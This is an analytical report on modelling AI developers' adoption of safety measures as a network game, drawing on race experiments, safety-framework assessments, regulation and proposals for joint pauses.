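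A stricter standard requires every choice a developer might make to be nearly the best one. Under it, the error is about 0.119 if each developer watches at most two others and adopting costs half of what the measure is worth. An earlier result by Do Dinh and Hollender implies that, if developers can watch any number of others, no quick method can guarantee an error below 0.5 at that cost unless every problem in PPAD can be solved quickly. Even an error of 0.058 may be too large for a forecast if developers are nearly indifferent between adopting and not adopting.

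Another option is to let some developers remain dissatisfied. In networks where each player watches at most two others, Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos can quickly find a mixed state in which almost three quarters of the players, or more, are at or very near their best response. This holds for any pattern. But the others might include the companies that matter most.

*Avoiding the Worst* (Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) studies a standard that sounds much weaker, requiring only that no player choose its worst option. With only two options, avoiding the worst one means choosing the best one, so the standard does not help in the adoption game. It could help if companies choose among many levels of a safety measure. Even then, finding such a state is in general as hard as finding an ordinary stable one.

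They found an exception for networks where players have many options and few neighbours. If no player has more than *d* neighbours and each has at least 2.72 × (*d*² + 1) options, there is always a state in which no player chooses its worst option, and a randomised method finds one quickly. In the six-developer network, where the large developers have four neighbours, this would require 47 levels of the measure. Few safety measures have that many meaningful levels, and we would learn very little about what a company does from knowing that it avoids the worst of 47.

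Ahunbay and colleagues also studied how many players can be content at once. When each player has two options, choosing at random leaves at least half of them content on average, so a few random attempts usually find a state where at least half are content. Guaranteeing any larger share is NP-hard in general games. For six developers, checking all 64 states is simpler. With the pattern 1 0 1 0 0, the best states leave only one developer wanting to switch. In one of them, P, Q and X are the adopters and R wants to join.

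### Diagnosing a simulation

The table lists common simulation problems and their likely causes. Recording the state after every switch helps. For example, the follower and free-rider that play matching pennies go through four states, but an analyst who records the state once per round sees only two of them.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step cycle | Developers move at the same time | Let them move one at a time |
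| Long cycle, or one that persists when developers take turns | Followers mixed with free-riders, one-way links or a non-monotone pattern | Check whether a stable state exists, then try other orders |
| Different orders give different results | Several stable states | List them and count how often each occurs |
| Slow settling | Very unequal link strengths, or partial effort that shifts gradually | Use coarser weights, or compute the stable states directly |

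## Testing the model's assumptions against real AI developers

The results so far assume that each developer makes its best choice given how many of its neighbours adopt, that links and response patterns stay the same, and that developers can see what their neighbours do. They also assume that adoption is a yes-or-no choice that each developer makes alone and freely. Real AI companies depart from all of these assumptions. Some of these differences make it harder for a network to settle, but others, such as legal duties and joint agreements, can make it easier.

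### How people respond to a rival

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to act as companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, two players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also earned 1.4 more per round, whatever the rival did. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front then won a prize of 100, or the two split it if they were level. But a player who won or tied could lose everything. This risk rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

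A player who looked only at the current round would always choose Unsafe. Over a whole race, the best choice can depend on what the rival does. The table shows a player's expected payoff if each player sticks to one choice for nine rounds, the average length of a race. Choosing Safe counts as adopting the safety practice.

| Maximum risk | Rival Unsafe: play Safe / Unsafe | Rival Safe: play Safe / Unsafe | Response pattern |
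|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.4 / 61.2 | 59 / 109.4 | 0 0 |
| 60% | 5.4 / 27.2 | 59 / 48.6 | 0 1 |
| 90% | 5.4 / 6.8 | 59 / 12.2 | 0 1 |

At 60% and 90%, the players are followers, who do best by matching each other. Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. Neither prediction held. The first may have failed because the response pattern in the table is the same at both levels.

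They then looked for other influences on 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The rival's last move was the most reliable predictor. Among players who were level with their rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 84% higher if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. This fits the idea that developers in a race are followers.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step that player was ahead. This result is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first move (*p* = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated odds of Unsafe were slightly higher for each step ahead. Choosing Unsafe also moves a player ahead, which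 makes cause and effect hard to separate, and the paper warns against reading these results as causal.

If companies respond to being ahead or behind, a state that looks stable may not last. Suppose A and B have both been choosing Safe, and A is half a step behind. Each chooses Unsafe if it is behind or if its rival chose Unsafe in the last round, and otherwise chooses Safe. If they ignored position, both would stay Safe. Instead, A chooses Unsafe in the next round and catches up. B then responds with Unsafe while A returns to Safe, which puts A half a step behind again, and the two rounds repeat forever. If only one company could revise its choice in each round, both would end up permanently Unsafe. An analyst can account for this by working out how a company responds when ahead and how it responds when behind, then checking whether a state is stable under both patterns.

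People are also less consistent than best responders. Fernández Domingos and Han's model of how strategies spread in a population fitted the data best when it allowed for a lot of random behaviour. In the six-developer network with a threshold of two, both stable states survive any single mistake, because the developer that made it wants to reverse it. But two mistakes close together can move the network from universal adoption to none, or back. For example, if P and Q both drop the measure by mistake, the other four may drop it too before either P or Q readopts it. With random mistakes, a network never settles permanently, though it may spend long periods in one state.

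Each player in this experiment had only one rival, so a response pattern had just two entries and could not be non-monotone. The experiment also could not show whether companies count adopters or watch one particular competitor. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) extended the race to groups of three to five, but the players were language models. It compared models with people only in two-player races.

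In those races, people chose Unsafe in 56% of the first five rounds, while the averages for seven models ranged from 17% to 83%. The rival's last move best predicted the choices of people and Claude Sonnet 5, whereas the gap between the players best predicted those of GPT-5-nano.

The larger races used two small OpenAI models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% when it was last. When the prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker, those rates rose to 63% and 50%, so leaders chose Unsafe more often than players in last place. Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal is a selection effect, since players that often choose Unsafe are more likely to be in the lead. Without the risk-taker description, GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time in every position.

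Adding players had no consistent effect on either model. It also changed the payoffs, so these races do not isolate the effect of having more rivals. They show that an analyst should be wary of using language models to stand in for companies, because the forecast would depend heavily on which model the analyst chose and how the prompt described the company.

### Who is linked to whom

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022) used simulations with up to 1,024 players to study how the arrangement of links changes the outcome of a race. Each player was always Safe or always Unsafe, knew exactly who its rivals were, and raced separately against each of its neighbours.

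When everyone raced everyone, the group tended to become Unsafe over a range of risks at which it would have been better off Safe. In short races where Unsafe development was 1.5 times as fast, this range was a 33% to 78% chance of disaster. Placing the players on a grid, where each had four neighbours, made almost no difference. Networks with a few highly connected players, or hubs, had much less Unsafe development.

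This benefit depended on adding up each player's payoffs across all its races. A hub took part in more races, so it could earn more in total, and others were then more likely to copy it. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each player's payoff by its number of neighbours, the benefit almost disappeared. The result therefore applies to AI companies only if well-connected ones earn more because of their connections.

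Cimpeanu and colleagues also made some players permanently Safe, starting with the best connected. In long races, doing this to the largest hub alone (0.1% of the population) usually made everyone Safe, even when the risk was so low that faster development would have been better for the group. Short races required more permanently Safe players, but still a small minority.

The players in these simulations imitate one another rather than calculate best responses. At each step, one player compares itself with a random neighbour and is more likely to copy that neighbour if it earns more. This difference can reverse a forecast. In the six-developer network with the pattern 1 0 0 0 0, each developer gains 1 if it or a neighbour adopts and loses 0.5 by adopting. With best responses, adoption by P and Y is stable. But P and Y earn 0.5 each while the other four earn 1, so if developers copy better-off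 neighbours, both adopters drop the measure and nobody picks it up again. Imitation can also preserve a state that best responses would end. If all six have adopted, nobody has a non-adopter to copy, although each would gain by dropping the measure alone.

Companies probably copy each other in some respects and decide for themselves in others. Other companies copied the form of Anthropic's safety framework, for instance, but wrote their own conditions for lowering safeguards. An analyst who is unsure which process dominates can simulate each and see whether the forecasts agree.

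Cimpeanu and colleagues did not map the links between actual developers, and they say they cannot be sure what that network looks like. Public records suggest some possible links. OpenAI and Anthropic have collaborated on safety evaluations, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has discussed common practices for comparing risks, as Williams and colleagues note. Companies may also share evaluators or investors, or hire one another's staff. None of this establishes a link in the adoption game, where two companies are linked only if one's adoption changes what the other gains by adopting. A shared evaluator might create such a link if tests developed for one client make testing cheaper for the next.

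When some links are uncertain, an analyst can put limits on the outcome if all developers are followers and their thresholds are fixed numbers. Under these conditions, an extra link never removes an adopter from the smallest or largest stable state. The analyst can therefore compute the smallest stable state using only the confirmed links, and the largest using every plausible link. Any stable state of the real network will include every adopter in the first and no one outside the second. This method fails for free-riders, because an extra link can lead one developer to drop out and another to join.

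Uncertainty about which developers are linked may matter more for judging how fragile adoption is than for judging whether it can last. Without the three links among P, Q and R, the six-developer network is a ring. Universal adoption is still stable with a threshold of two, but each developer has only the two neighbours it needs. If X permanently drops the practice, all the others eventually drop it too, whereas in the full network the other five keep it.

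### What developers can see of one another

A company with a marginal-risk clause has to find out whether a rival's model is dangerously capable, whether it lacks comparable safeguards, and whether lowering its own safeguards would leave the overall risk roughly unchanged. Williams and colleagues consider all three checks difficult and note that the published frameworks do not explain how companies carry them out.

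A company can find it hard to judge even its own model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections without having established that the model needed them. To judge a rival's model, a company may have to rely on announcements that are incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests. Safeguards are even harder to assess, because companies keep some of them confidential and not all of them show in a model's behaviour. Two companies may also achieve similar protection by different methods.

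Outside testers can provide some of this information. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, a research organisation, tried to break the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions and found large differences between them. Such a test is more useful to a follower than a rival's announcement, though it covers only the safeguards that an outsider can attack.

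Most of the errors that worry Williams and colleagues involve overestimating a rival's capabilities or underestimating its safeguards. A company that makes either error will conclude too readily that the rival is dangerous and unprotected, and may then lower its own safeguards.

The damage from such errors depends on the threshold. Suppose every developer in the six-developer network has adopted, but each fails to recognise a neighbour's safeguards 10% of the time, independently for each neighbour. With a threshold of two, a large developer needs to recognise any two of its four neighbours, so it wrongly leaves about 0.4% of the time. A small developer needs to recognise both of its neighbours, so it wrongly leaves 19% of the time. If a large developer instead requires all four neighbours to adopt, it wrongly leaves 34% of the time. Each wrong departure also gives the neighbours a genuine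 reason to leave.

Repeated errors of this kind keep a network from settling. But if the error is consistent, so that P never recognises Q's safeguards while Q recognises P's, the link in effect runs only one way. As earlier sections showed, when some links are one-way, followers still settle under a random order of moves, but free-riders may have no stable state.

Public promises are an imperfect substitute for direct observation. In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and four more joined later. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve of the twenty had done so by December 2025. Of the other eight, six had published no framework, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its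 devices, according to METR's list of these documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

A developer can also publish a framework without following it. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute concluded that reassuring statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from those companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy" for practice. The institute campaigns to reduce AI risk, and its assessment does not measure how often companies break particular promises. Its conclusions are still a good reason to check whether a rival has actually adopted a measure before counting it as an adopter.

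### What counts as adoption, and for how long

Whether a company counts as having adopted a safety framework depends on what the framework must contain. The table shows METR's count of how many of the twelve published frameworks included each of several elements in December 2025.

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
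| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing designed to bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

Measured adoption is even lower under stricter criteria. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%.

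The index's grades for safety frameworks also vary widely. The next table includes each company's overall grade and the one from six months earlier, as reported by the Future of Life Institute.

| Company | Full framework published? | Framework grade | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | yes | B− | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | yes | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | yes | C | C | C |
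| Meta | yes | C− | D | D+ |
| xAI | yes | D | D | F |
| Z.ai | no | D− | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | no | D− | D− | D− |
| DeepSeek | no | F | D | F |
| Mistral | no | F | not graded | F |

A model that recorded only whether a company had published a framework would group xAI with Anthropic, although xAI's framework grade is much closer to that of Z.ai, which has no published framework. Overall grades fell for four companies and rose for one. These grades average expert opinions on many practices, so they cannot show whether one company's decline caused another's. They also give little support to the idea that weaker companies are steadily catching up with the leaders.

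A yes-or-no measure can also hide weakening commitments among companies that still count as adopters. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approach certain danger thresholds. The institute reports that some of them cited conditions that depend on competitors. All four still have published frameworks, and METR had counted them among the eight companies with conditions for halting development. Counting published frameworks would therefore miss the fall in unconditional pledges to pause.

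These results are compatible with the adoption game if each level of the measure is treated separately. Suppose developers in the six-developer network will publish a framework if one neighbour does, but will promise to halt development only if three neighbours do. Universal publication is then stable, but the promise is stable only when nobody makes it. The network still settles in this case, because at each level, having more neighbours adopt never makes a developer less willing to adopt. However, the spread of the easiest level is no evidence that the harder one will follow.

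The way a developer responds to its rivals also changes over time. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023. The second came thirteen months after the first, but five of the nine appeared between February and July 2026. Not every revision changed how Anthropic responds to rivals, but the February rewrite did. In PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, says unilateral commitments did not seem to make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

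Such a change is easy to confuse with an ordinary switch. A company that drops a measure after its rivals do may still be following the same pattern. If its rivals haven't changed their behavior, its pattern has probably changed, or the analyst misidentified it. Dated versions of a framework help to tell these cases apart because they show whether the company rewrote its rule or only applied it.

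Occasional changes do not prevent a network from settling. On a two-way network of followers, adding or removing a link, or changing a threshold by one, allows at most two extra switches, because it shifts the potential by at most 1 and each switch uses up at least ½. Ten such changes would raise the six-developer network's limit from 48 switches to 68. But if companies rewrite their rules about as often as they respond to one another, the network may never have time to settle, and the state it would eventually reach under today's rules is then a poor forecast.

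### Legal duties

A law can turn a follower or free-rider into a fixed adopter, but only of the practices the law requires. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the company has considerable choice over what those thresholds are. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the AI model has not yet reached. New York has also passed a frontier AI law, the RAISE Act. Before treating any of these as a fixed constraint, an analyst should check whether it is in force and which companies it covers.

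Requiring companies to follow their own frameworks may make conditional rules more predictable, but the rules remain conditional, because a company whose framework contains a marginal-risk clause can use it and still comply. Williams and colleagues find that the EU code appears to let companies compare their models with openly available ones when deciding how well to protect against theft. It is less clear whether companies may do this for other safeguards.

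Laws aimed at the largest developers can help a network settle. If a law makes P, Q and R adopt, the small developers X, Y and Z have only neighbours whose choices are fixed, so each makes its best choice once and keeps it. The network settles even with the pattern 1 0 1 0 0, under which the six developers would otherwise keep switching forever. Whether the safety measure spreads beyond the companies the law covers depends on the other developers' patterns. X, Y and Z all adopt if they have the pattern 1 0 1 0 0 or are followers with a threshold of two, but none of them adopts if they are free-riders with the pattern 1 0 0 0 0.

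As with the White House accord, government pressure makes it harder to tell whether companies influence one another. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the US government asked it to, after the government had told Anthropic to restrict two of its models.

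A badly placed rule can make the final product less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer of a general-purpose system and a specialist who adapts it for a particular use. The developer first invests in safety, then the specialist adds to it, and the two share the revenue, which grows with the final level of safety. Each player's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The table shows the results when they share the revenue equally and each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue.

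| Legal minimum | Developer's safety level | Final safety level | Developer's gain | Specialist's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

In the second row, the developer free-rides on the specialist's legal duty, investing nothing because the law will force the specialist to reach 0.49 anyway. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist lowers final safety to that minimum.

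In the third row, both players gain more than they would without regulation. Each benefits from the other's extra effort but would cut back its own if the law allowed it. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

The finding concerns rules that apply only to the specialists downstream, whereas SB 53 applies to large developers, so it does not imply that weak rules for model developers backfire. The model also leaves out competition between developers, so it cannot show whether a measure will spread from one to another. The finding is mainly useful to an analyst as a warning to include suppliers and customers in the network when a law applies to only some of them.

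### Acting together

Developers that can make agreements may be able to move together out of a stable state that none would leave on its own. Suppose nobody has adopted in the six-developer network, and an adopter's payoff is again 2 for each adopting neighbour, minus 3. No developer gains by adopting alone, but if P, Q and R adopt together, each gains 1 and none benefits from breaking the agreement. The small developers then adopt too. Once everyone has adopted, no group gains by dropping the practice together, because each member would exchange a positive payoff for zero. Universal adoption is therefore the only lasting outcome when developers can make agreements.

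The agreement needs enough members. If only P and Q adopt, each has one adopting neighbour and loses 1, so both want to leave unless another developer joins first. An agreement among free-riders is harder to sustain, because each member would like to leave while the others stay. It would need a law or a penalty for leaving.

This may explain why companies have weakened their own pledges to pause while publicly calling for a joint pause, a combination the Future of Life Institute criticises. A follower would do both if too few of its rivals had paused to meet its threshold. But so would a company that expected no agreement and wanted credit for proposing one. To tell them apart, we would need to see whether the company accepts a binding proposal when one is available.

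Several such proposals appeared in the second half of 2026. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the speed of automated AI development. In November, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block dangerous training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

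If a legally required delay binds every leading developer, none of them can gain an advantage over the others by skipping it. This removes much of the competitive disadvantage that makes them followers. Developers outside the law's reach could still skip the delay, so its effect would still depend on how strongly the covered companies respond to those rivals.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that benefit the companies they are supposed to control, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). In the adoption game, a rule could settle the network and still fit this description, for example by imposing costs that only large developers can bear. Assessing the objection would require comparing what each developer gains and loses under the rule, and checking whether any small developers would leave the market, which the game does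 not allow them to do.
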